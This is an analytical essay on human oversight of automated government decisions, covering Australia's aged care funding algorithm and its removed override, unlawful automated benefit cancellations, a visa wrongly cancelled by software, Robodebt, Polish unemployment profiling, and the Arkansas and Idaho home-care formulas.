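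Money is also limited, and the department presents standardisation as a way to share it out consistently. An assessor sees the needs of the client she is visiting, but not those of the people still waiting, whose care the same budget has to cover. If assessors can raise levels whenever they feel strongly, the clients who do best may be those who argue well or have a determined relative. Dutch students once had to hope that an official would not notice their car, and that kind of discretion is not worth bringing back.

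This argument is serious, but Pugh's figures only partly support it. A jurisdiction that approves many high-level packages may have lenient assessors, or frailer residents who live further from family. Money can go unspent because assessors approved too much care or because clients could not find a provider with enough staff.

But consistency is worth having only if the shared answer is roughly right, since an algorithm that underrates dementia by one level will do so every time. A commentary in the trade publication Aged Care Insite points out that the tool combines 11 validated assessment instruments, each with its own error rate, and argues that the errors compound. Errors in separate measures can also cancel out, so this needs to be checked. No studies have examined how well the combined assessment predicts the services people need or what happens to them. The commentary adds that the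 algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, and that the government removed the override against expert advice.

When staff asked how they could know that the algorithm would be right, the department's prepared answer was that it had been built on more than 22,000 assessments from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. That figure is accurate for the trial as a whole, but there was much less evidence on some of the most relevant conditions. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the trial data for the department. Its report, which is among the released papers, noted that fewer than 3 percent of participants had completed the instruments for incontinence and geriatric depression, probably because the others did not meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors also used the cognition tests very little in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded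 them how important the tests were.

In its review, Taylor Fry considered it prudent to run a new classification system for a while without letting it determine funding. The possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision was "an important consideration" in its opinion. The review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove that human. The department could fairly cite the review to support using the algorithm, but not to support making it binding.

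The department's case against the old system is stronger than its case against overrides of every kind. A law could confine overrides to defined grounds, require written reasons and make the department publish the rate for each region. If assessors in one state then raised levels five times as often as those in another, the public could see the difference and ask why. The software already collected reasons, and the department already planned to monitor who used the button. It used these tools to enforce a ban, but they were also most of what it needed to supervise limited discretion.

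### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the promised exception

In April 2026 the Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential for protecting older people. The government's first concessions were narrower. On 3 June it announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the assessment tool had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their cases were. The health minister, Mark Butler, also ordered a three-month review of the tool, but it did not include human oversight, according to Egan's *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (2026).

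Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, then introduced a bill to restore the override. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it. According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. It would also require more transparent decision notices and allow backdated reassessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025.

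The bill passed the Senate, although the governing Labor party opposed it. Around that time the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a new layer of human intervention that the government would design itself (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). By mid-August the bill had stalled in the lower house, where Labor moved to shut down debate on it, according to Aged Care Insite.

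The government responded with an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. Liao writes that the pathway lets assessors change the system's inputs, but that the algorithm still determines the funding. If so, the pathway makes data easier to correct but does not change the legal position.

The Ombudsman published his findings on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Staff had no authority to replace a result, even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. One called for plain-language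 explanations, a route to review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October.

The Ombudsman's findings support the claim that staff could not correct errors, but he did not examine the algorithm's clinical accuracy, so nobody can tell from them how common wrong results were. The department responded by citing its 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 others from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

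He recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which in official language is much weaker than agreeing, and pointed to its escalation process. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets classifications and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

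In *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, Yesil (2026) writes that a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate changes to the law so that human assessors can override the algorithm. The committee blamed faulty scoring for delays that push people into hospital or residential care too early. Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, reasonably objects that an override does not repair the software. An override helps a client only if the assessor notices the mistake and is willing to act on it.

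Much will depend on what the government means by "exceptional". If the algorithm regularly underrates the needs of people who seem capable in the morning and become confused at night, a route for exceptional circumstances might exclude them because their cases are common. The Ombudsman proposed a power to depart from clinically inappropriate results, which would cover these cases however many there were.

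### Unemployment benefits: a power that the software left out

The Australian health department was telling aged care staff that they had no legal power to use a button in their software. Meanwhile, another part of the government had been discovering that officials who stopped people's unemployment payments had a legal power they couldn't use, because their software had no button for it.

Australians who receive income support while looking for work have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises those who repeatedly fail to do so. A job seeker who collects enough demerits enters a "Penalty Zone". There, a first failure costs one week's payment and a second costs two. After a third, the payment stops, and the person has to wait four weeks and reapply. Before each penalty, an official at Services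 Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse.

Until April 2022, the official had to consider only whether the person had an excuse. If there was none, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act provided that the Secretary, the head of the employment department, "must, in accordance with that instrument, determine" a penalty ("that instrument" was a set of rules about penalties). An amendment then replaced this wording with "the Secretary may determine". Even when there was no excuse, the official now also had to consider whether stopping the payment was appropriate in the person's circumstances.

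In its explanation of the bill, the government gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. The job seeker has failed to comply, perhaps without a good excuse, but taking away a month's income would be absurd.

The software kept working as it had before the amendment. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system cancelled the payment automatically as soon as an official recorded a failure without an excuse. Officials had no step at which to decide against cancellation, and they did not consider doing so on their own initiative. It seems they could prevent a cancellation only by recording an excuse they did not accept.

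Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments in this way, and the Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. Another 45 people had payments cancelled automatically, under a related section, after the Secretary had ordered a pause. The finding of unlawfulness concerns how officials and software reached the decisions, so some of the 964 might have lost their payments anyway if an official had weighed their circumstances. Nobody can now say how many.

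Arguing that the computer had exercised the discretion would not have saved the cancellations, because the software applied the old "must" without weighing anybody's circumstances. Australian law does let the Secretary use computer programs to make social security decisions, which then count as the Secretary's own. The courts have not settled whether a person has to exercise every discretion.

The case is also a problem for any test of whether a human was involved. A trained official judged whether each job seeker had an excuse, and she had the authority and competence to stop the penalty. But no human was involved in deciding whether to cancel, which was a separate legal question. An agency could therefore truthfully say that an official had been part of every case, even though it had automated the choice that parliament wanted a person to make.

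### How two agencies missed one word

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the policy, believed the amendment would bring the law into line with existing practice, so it planned no changes to practice. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. As a result, DEWR told the Ombudsman, the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

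Services Australia came close to catching the problem. When it saw a draft of the bill in April 2021, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". The two agencies met within days. In an email afterwards, DEWR repeated that the bill was meant to support existing processes and recorded that Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

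After the amendment, the usual checks could not find the error, because finding it required comparing the software with the statute. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, the department's own description of what the system should do. Software that cancelled would pass if the rule was "no excuse, so cancel". Services Australia checked for decisions that the law did not support, but it assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

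External lawyers finally did so in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. The department received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the draft advice had given the department enough to act on, and that by waiting it appeared to have left job seekers to bear the risk. The Ombudsman was told only at the end of 2024. Parliament had also required the Secretary to set up a framework of digital protections covering natural justice, transparency and bias, but more than three years later the framework did not exist.

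It is harder to say whether the officials had organisational permission. No manager forbade them to spare a job seeker, whereas the health department forbade aged care assessors to change a level. But managers had not changed the procedures, and officials could hardly ask to use a power they had never heard of. An official who told a job seeker in 2023 that the system would cancel the payment as soon as she recorded the missed appointment would have described the software correctly. She would have been wrong, though probably in good faith, to add that the law required it.

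DEWR accepted all the recommendations addressed to it, and did the same after the Ombudsman's further report that December, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). It has been reviewing the individual cancellations and arranging compensation. The computer system had faults well beyond one missing step. In a review completed in June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable and could give no assurance about the decisions it produced.

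A screen with the options "cancel" and "do not cancel" would make it technically possible for officials to choose, but they would still have to know how. The amended section does not list the circumstances they should consider. The Ombudsman recommended yearly training in using discretion for staff who make these decisions, and asked DEWR not to resume cancellations until its policies, processes and software all complied with the law. Without such guidance, an official with hundreds of cases and a default of "cancel" may keep cancelling despite having the power not to.

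## Powers that staff had and did not use

In October 2023, software at Australia's Department of Home Affairs unlawfully cancelled a man's visa. Officials said that nothing could be done, but the department had the document that proved the mistake and the power to correct it. It took more than two months to do so. The aged care assessors, by contrast, had no legal power to change a level.

### Mr D's visa

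The man appears as Mr D in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025). He was a foreign citizen living in Australia with his wife and two children, and he had applied for a protection visa, the kind refugees need. He held a temporary visa, called a Bridging Visa A, while he waited for the department to decide his application.

The department refused the protection visa, and Mr D went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal split the family's case between two divisions and declined his request to hear the two parts together. Its General Division set aside the refusal and sent his application back to the department for a new decision. Three months later, the Migration and Refugee Division sent his wife's application back too, but said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because the General Division had already dealt with him.

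Mr D had therefore won, but the department's record of the second decision showed only that the division had no jurisdiction. It did not show whether this was because his application was defective or because another tribunal member had already decided it. The entry triggered the automatic cancellation of his bridging visa, under a rule for people who have not applied for review in the way the law requires.

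Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. The department told Mr D to apply again. He did, and it rejected the application as invalid on the ground that he had no valid visa application awaiting a decision. This was wrong in fact and in law. It rejected his next application because nobody had revoked or set aside the cancellation. That reason was accurate, but the Ombudsman called the rejection unreasonable because the department had all the information it needed to see that the cancellation was unlawful, and should have revoked it.

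By then Mr D's employer had suspended him because he had no visa, and the family had no income. He and his wife told the department this. In its replies to his complaints, the department said that "once a decision had been made on an application it cannot be reviewed" and told him to stop making fresh complaints about the matter. He applied a third time, and the department accepted the application and granted the visa.

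The Ombudsman's account doesn't suggest that the facts changed between the second application and the third. The department could therefore have reviewed its decision, even though its reply said "It cannot be reviewed". Whoever wrote the reply may not have had that power, since complaints staff often cannot reopen a decision themselves. But instead of implying that Mr D should give up, they could have written "I can't review this, but the visa section can", and he would have known where to send the tribunal's decision.

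The first mistake also led to others. The software relied on an incomplete entry, and the department then used the resulting cancellation as a reason to refuse him again. Anyone who read the tribunal's decision, which the lawyer had supplied at the start, could have prevented the later mistakes.

When the visa finally came, the department told Mr D his status "has been corrected", but did not apologise or tell him about the government's compensation scheme for defective administration. When the Ombudsman asked about compensation, the department replied that Mr D had not applied and that its website had information about the scheme. It has since agreed to all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, which include apologies for the cancellation and both refusals, and a review of why the correction took so long.

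### Robodebt: what staff could and could not do

The officials in Mr D's case had the proof in front of them, whereas under Robodebt the department that ran Australia's Centrelink benefit offices tried to ensure that officials would seldom see any proof.

From 2015, the scheme divided each person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, by 26 and compared this average with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they failed to (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026).

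Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Her average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, so the software counts $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. An official could see from her payslips in a minute or two that she hid nothing.

The process did allow for this, because the average applied only where the person had not provided other information that the department accepted. But it left little room for an official to help. According to a passage of the royal commission's report, reposted by Self-Employed Australia, compliance officers had previously taken part in such reviews. Under the new scheme, most cases were to run entirely online, "to reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side. The predicted savings depended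 on this, so every call in which an official went through someone's payslips reduced them.

The New Daily's *Robodebt victims told to borrow to pay* (2022) reports on case studies, presented to the commission in November 2022, that describe Centrelink staff refusing to help with inquiries. People were told to borrow money or use their credit cards to pay. Some were so traumatised that they refused to deal with Centrelink again, even when they were entitled to payments.

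Staff describe pressure from their superiors. One worker quoted by Riotact (2023) wrote that managers had advised staff that "it was nothing to do with us" and told them "to shut up and just do our job". Another, who resigned over Robodebt, recalled being taught a duty of care towards clients but wrote, "I couldn't help them with Robodebt." She remembered frontline staff getting barely any information when the scheme began. Macdonald (2023) points out in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that the commission's report also describes anonymous public servants who felt silenced when they raised concerns.

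An order to shut up forbids an official to object to the scheme, but it does not clearly forbid her to correct one debt when someone hands her a payslip, although a nervous employee might well take it that way. She also did not need any power over the debt to explain that the software had spread a year's wages evenly and that payslips would disprove the result. Unless managers banned even that explanation, staff could have helped some of the people they turned away without breaking the rules. Such a ban would have been much harsher than a refusal to let staff override debts.

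Frontline staff could not have stopped the averaging, however, and most had no way of knowing that it was unlawful. The government's social services department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but in April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. A Centrelink worker who doubted the debts in mid-2017 would therefore have been disagreeing with the Ombudsman. The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke social security law.

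The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" on new programmes and better ways for staff to give feedback. It also called for contact in person and by telephone as well as online. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia. Consultation would let staff report recurring faults, but they also need permission to correct individual wrong debts.

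### Poland: an override that counsellors rarely used

Counsellors in Polish job centres could override the software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance" from 2014 to 2019. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe a 24-item questionnaire. The software took eight answers from existing records, and the counsellor chose the rest from fixed lists while interviewing the person. The software then converted the answers into points and used them to assign a profile. About a third of unemployed people were assigned the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes, and they had no right to appeal.

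The counsellor was therefore the only person who could readily correct a wrong profile. She had to type a justification, and she saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered every change. The ministry could check what she had done. According to the labour ministry's figures, counsellors altered 0.58 percent of profiles, and 49.3 percent of counsellors had altered at least one.

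Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, report from ministry data that staff accepted 99.4 percent of profiles in the first half-year, and that nearly a third of job centres changed none. They think corrections probably became more common afterwards, though later research still puts them below 4 percent.

A Polish counsellor who said "the computer put you in the third profile and I can't change it" would have been wrong, regardless of how often counsellors overrode the computer. It is much less clear whether the override rate shows that counsellors deferred to the computer.

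Officials override a system only when they think an outcome is wrong and act on that opinion. Suppose counsellors change six profiles in a thousand. If they thought eight were wrong, they corrected three-quarters of those. If they thought 200 were wrong, they corrected 3 percent. The override rate is the same in both cases, but only in the second are the counsellors deferring to the system. For software that only adds up wages, a rate of 0.58 percent might be desirable.

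The better evidence comes from a 2019 survey by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, which covered one randomly chosen member of staff in each of 190 job centres. A third of staff said that when a profile seemed wrong to them, they mostly (24 percent) or always (9 percent) left it unchanged. Another 9 percent corrected about half of such profiles, 40 percent corrected most, and 18 percent corrected all of them.

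But these answers are a little puzzling. If "mostly" means three times out of four and "mostly not" means one in four, staff corrected nearly 60 percent of the profiles they thought were wrong. Since they corrected fewer than 4 percent of all profiles, they can have thought at most about 7 percent were wrong. Yet in an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44 percent of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. Staff may not have bothered to dispute the results of a tool they found useless, and they may have exaggerated how often they corrected profiles they thought were wrong.

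Counsellors could also influence a profile before the software produced it. The list of 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought employers were put off by the lack of an address, and poor self-presentation if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. A counsellor who chooses answers to get a particular profile disagrees with the computer without overriding it, so she is counted in the statistics as having accepted the result.

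Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the data behind the profiles were unreliable, that the designers had misapplied the statistical model, and that they had adjusted the formula to fit assumptions made in advance. So accuracy alone is unlikely to explain why counsellors changed so few profiles. More overrides would not necessarily have helped unemployed people, though. In its training material, the ministry told counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not match their answers, which invited counsellors to use the power against people they distrusted.

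### Why officials leave a power unused

Some officials did not know they had the power, including the Australian officials who stopped unemployment payments after the law changed. Ignorance explains much less in Poland, where an on-screen message mentioned changes to profiles and about half the counsellors had made at least one change.

The need to justify a change is a better explanation there. Counsellors could accept a profile without giving a reason, but had to write one to reject it. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and the average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. Even a two-minute justification would have made the interview more than a third longer, and it might also have drawn the ministry's attention. Dropping the requirement would bring back the problem of officials helping whomever they choose. A job centre could instead ask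 for reasons for a random sample of accepted profiles, so that agreeing with the computer would not always be easier.

Trust in the output may explain Mr D's case, in which officials seem to have believed the department's own records over the tribunal's decision. It fits the Polish evidence less well. For many counsellors the computer was the "ultimate decision maker", as GISWatch puts it, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. Telling these staff that computers make mistakes would achieve little, because they already think so.

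Instructions can stop an official from using her powers even when she knows she has them and thinks the outcome is wrong, as some Robodebt staff did. Instructions are easier to investigate than an official's private beliefs because they are usually recorded in emails or manuals.

These causes also combine. A counsellor with a queue outside her door may start by skipping the justification to save time, and after a year of accepting profiles she may no longer ask whether they are right.

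### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

If officials so often don't use their powers, a law that requires a human to have the final say may protect claimants less than intended. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask. They are poor at judging when an algorithm's advice is wrong, so letting them override it does not reliably improve decisions. Green argues that the policies can also do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt while leaving its faults in place.

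Poland's tool for profiling unemployed people was designed to be only advisory, with the counsellor making the final decision, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). But each counsellor saw one person at a time, and no number of individual overrides would have repaired the formula. Counsellors had the power to reject the tool's results for about four years before outsiders and judges stopped it. The digital rights organisation Fundacja Panoptykon called for a right of appeal and won a court case that forced the ministry to disclose the scoring rules. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the profiling law in 2018, and the government dropped the tool the following year.

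Overseers may fail partly because of the conditions they work in. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. Her study of the Polish algorithm identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that affect how well frontline staff can oversee it. A ministry can reduce caseloads or change what staff must do on screen, but it can do little about how people handle probabilities. Even under the conditions they worked in, 58 percent of the surveyed staff said they always or mostly corrected results they thought were wrong.

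Green's evidence also applies better to misjudged scores than to plain factual errors. It is hard to tell whether a score of 0.7 should have been 0.5, but the officials handling Mr D's case only had to read a tribunal decision to see that he had won. Abolishing overrides because officials handle scores badly would leave people like him with nobody at the department who could act on a factual error.

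This reply justifies keeping the power to override, but that power is not a good reason to adopt a doubtful algorithm. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, to have evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to submit both to public review. He does not propose to remove people from decisions. His proposal seems right, and the evidence would not have been hard to collect for the Polish tool. The ministry could have planted errors in a batch of files, given them to counsellors under a normal caseload with the green warning on the screen, and counted how many of the errors they corrected.

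## Whether staff could explain the decision

It is hard to notice that a result is wrong without knowing how the software reached it. Many officials have told claimants that they don't know, and this may well have been true. But there are four reasons an official might be unable to explain an outcome.

The rules may be secret, because the office or its supplier wants to protect a trade secret or stop people from tailoring their answers. The model may be so hard to interpret that even someone with full access to it cannot explain in ordinary terms why it produced a particular number. Only someone else may know how the system works, such as a central policy unit or the contractor that wrote the code. Or the office may never have trained the official, although a colleague could quickly explain the result.

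An official may be unable to explain a decision because the office keeps the rule secret, leaves it with a contractor or doesn't teach it to counter staff, or because the model is hard to interpret. Only the last of these is a property of the model. The others can prevent an official from explaining even a simple rule, such as one that adds three numbers and refuses anyone whose total is below 18. If the model has a million learned weights, she may be unable to say why a claimant scored 0.71 even if the office publishes every weight, trains her and has the developer sit beside her. To help her, the office would need a different model or a tool that shows how the score changes when one fact changes.

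When a public body blames complicated software for its failure to explain a refusal, the cause may therefore be its own choices about disclosure, contracts or training. Two American states made such choices when they automated decisions about home care for disabled people.

### "That's what the computer is showing me"

Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled people at home through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until 2013 a state nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help to award. After that the nurse asked more than 280 questions but still set the hours herself, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who represented claimants. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes into ARChoices and had an algorithm set the hours instead. It sorted people into 23 groups,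 each with a fixed number of weekly hours.

Under the old programmes a person could get up to 48 or 56 hours of home-based care a week, depending on age. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the algorithm limited most people to fewer than 40.

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and cannot use her hands. She needs help to get out of bed, wash and use the toilet, and for years she had 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a laptop and told her that she would get 32, although her condition had not improved. Dobbs recalls in The Guardian's *What happened when a 'wildly irrational' algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) that when she protested, the assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me." Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who challenged the cuts, remembers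 nurses saying, "It's not me; it's the computer."

Both remarks were accurate about where the number came from, since the department no longer let its nurses decide the hours. The nurses also had little chance of explaining the number. Only about 60 of the answers they recorded affected the hours, and for some people a score of three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month. A nurse who did not know which items affected the hours could not have told Dobbs what had changed.

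Legal Aid of Arkansas reports that her superiors (the director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff) testified that they did not understand the algorithm, could not explain it, and knew of nobody in the department who could. Legal Aid's guide gives the claimants' side of a lawsuit, but here it describes what the department's own officials told a court.

### What came out in court

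The person who could explain the algorithm was Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had designed it. During a federal lawsuit in 2016, De Liban asked him to work out from an assessment report which group the person assessed belonged in. Fries did this for Ethel Jacobs, an elderly plaintiff, and his result differed from the state software's. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that there had been a mistake and that the state would restore her hours.

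The department's software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that left out problems with diabetes. Fries later reported that the omission had disadvantaged about 19 percent of beneficiaries, though he considered the choice of version a marginal call and did not call it an error. The vendor did admit an error in coding cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

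Fries needed only a short time to work through Jacobs's case. The algorithm filled 16 pages, which made it harder to learn, and few people could have followed it unaided. But it worked like a flowchart, so someone could trace the path to every result, and software that follows a flowchart can also print the path it took. The main problem was that the designer was in Michigan, a vendor ran the code, and nobody in the department had learned to check the code against the design.

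The algorithm assigned people to groups, but the department chose how many hours each group got, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers. Fries told The Guardian that his system divides whatever care the state is willing to fund and does not calculate how much care a person needs. He could therefore explain why Jacobs belonged in a particular group, but no record remained to show why that group should get its number of hours.

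Fries has defended the complexity of his system by saying that his washing machine isn't simple either. A more detailed tool can distinguish between people whom a crude one would treat alike, and he thinks the public eventually has to trust the experts who built it. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants every claimant to understand every line, but people can see for themselves whether a washing machine has cleaned their clothes. In Arkansas, a nurse could see that a woman's hours of help had almost halved although she needed as much as before, but the nurse had no way to find out why. A hearing is unlikely to uncover a coding error if neither side knows the code. By De Liban's count, 196 people had appealed at one point and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds.

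How much harm the algorithm did overall is less clear. A departmental review in May 2016 found that the algorithm had cut the hours of 47 percent of beneficiaries, or roughly 4,000 people. Officials said that many others gained hours and that the nurses' discretion had been open to favouritism. The department published no figures on the size of the gains or losses. The claimants in the later state case alleged an average cut of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), but people who sue are likely to have lost more than most.

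That case began in January 2017, when Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and six others sued in a state court. They won a temporary order protecting their own hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it that November. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the algorithm for anyone. His reason, according to the department, was that the public notice of the new rule had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change. He did not decide whether nurses had to be able to explain a result.

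The department could therefore fix the problem by announcing the rule properly. It held public hearings and issued a new rule, which took effect on 1 October 2018, and the judge lifted his ban (Arkansas Supreme Court, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). The Guardian's claim that the courts finally threw the algorithm out in 2018 is too simple. The department switched to a different method in January 2019, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. That method still used algorithms, and it classed 30 percent of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side.

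### Idaho: a sum that a judge could not follow

Idaho's software was much simpler. It set an annual budget for each disabled adult in a home-care programme by starting from a fixed amount and adding or subtracting sums for age, living situation and particular needs. Anyone with the table of amounts could have done this on a calculator. For a woman known as K.C., the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

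The assessors who visited claimants ticked boxes and did not need to know the dollar amounts. The software filled those in and put the total into a notice. When claimants asked how the state had arrived at large cuts, it refused to disclose the formula and called the reasons "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties organisation that represents them.

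In *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho considered the notice. By then the department was attaching the completed assessment and the budget spreadsheet, and it argued that people could compare them with the previous year's to see what had changed. Winmill tried this for K.S. and could not work out why her budget had fallen by $8,668.41. Her condition seemed unchanged, but the form was different, and perhaps the amounts for some needs were too.

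The American constitution requires a state to follow due process when it takes away a benefit that people are entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this includes notice detailed enough for a person to challenge the facts and how officials applied the law to those facts. Medicaid's regulations also require the notice to give reasons. Winmill concluded that Idaho's notice had to summarise any changes in the person's circumstances that affected the budget and any in the system, such as new amounts or a new formula. An appeals court upheld his decision in 2015.

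The department objected that its assessors could not explain dollar amounts they had never had to learn. Winmill agreed, but he did not accept this as a reason to omit the explanation. An assessor knew what she had recorded differently from last year and why. Officials at headquarters knew whether the state had reduced what it paid for hearing loss. Each could write the part they understood. A former assessor estimated that her part would take at most 30 minutes.

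The department's other objection was cost. It wanted two more analysts, for $131,600 a year, and warned that upgrading the database could cost millions. With roughly 3,600 people in the programme, the analysts would have cost about $37 per person per year. That was a real expense for a state agency with no money set aside for the posts, but K.S. had lost more than 200 times the per-person cost. Winmill thought the department had overstated the cost by assuming that it had to write each claimant's legal defence.

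Secrecy came up again four years later, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). Assessors used a copyrighted booklet to score claimants' abilities, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Claimants could look at the questions and answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing. The publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and teach people to answer for a better score. Judge Winmill took these concerns seriously but pointed out that nobody can prove a scoring error without the scores. He suggested releasing only the relevant pages, under a confidentiality order. The ACLU of Idaho reports that another judge later ruled much the same way on the manual for a different assessment.

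The budget tool would have been flawed even if staff could have explained its decisions. The department started with 3,512 records but built the tool on 733, largely because many of the others were wrong or incomplete. The department's own estimates implied that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of people too little. In an earlier period, staff had raised 62 percent of the individual budgets they reconsidered. Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that using it was in itself a violation of due process. The parties settled and the state promised a new tool, but according to the ACLU of Idaho's page, updated in November 2025, it has yet to introduce a fair one.

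### Describing the system and giving a reason

Idaho's notice told people how the state calculated budgets. It did not tell them why their own budget had fallen.

An invented example shows the difference. An office scores mobility and eating from 0 to 3, with higher scores meaning more need. It multiplies the mobility score by 4 and the eating score by 3, then adds 5 points for living alone. A total of 18 or more brings 32 hours of care a week, and a total of 10 to 17 brings 20. Last year a woman who lives alone scored 3 for mobility and 1 for eating, so her total was 12 + 3 + 5 = 20. This year the assessor scored her mobility at 2. Her total is now 8 + 3 + 5 = 16, so she loses 12 hours of care a week.

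The office could explain her result by telling her that the assessor recorded that one person can now lift her out of bed, which lowered her mobility score from 3 to 2 and left her total two points short of 18. If she still needs two people to lift her, she would then know which entry to dispute. A letter saying only that the office scores her mobility, eating and living situation and sets her hours by the total would be accurate, but it would not explain her result, because the office could send the same letter to everybody.

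Suppose a man scored 16 in both years and lost the same 12 hours because the office had raised the cut-off from 16 to 18. The general letter would be the same as hers, word for word. But he would have no entry to correct and could only challenge the new cut-off.

The invented office can find these reasons by comparing two years' records. If its model were too complicated for that, an official could rerun a case with one entry changed and see whether the hours came back. This is useful, but it can produce several answers. Raising the woman's eating score from 1 to 2 would also restore her hours, by bringing her total to 19. The software cannot determine which of the two entries, if either, is wrong, so someone who knows her has to decide.

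A specific reason for a decision can reveal details that a general description of the algorithm would not. In Arkansas, De Liban found that an assessor had recorded a claimant who was an amputee as having no foot problems.

### Is the aged care formula a black box?

"Black box" can mean that outsiders are not allowed to see how a system works, or that seeing it would not help them. Both meanings have come up in the Australian dispute over the algorithm that sets home care funding. Assessors have no legal power to override the algorithm's result.

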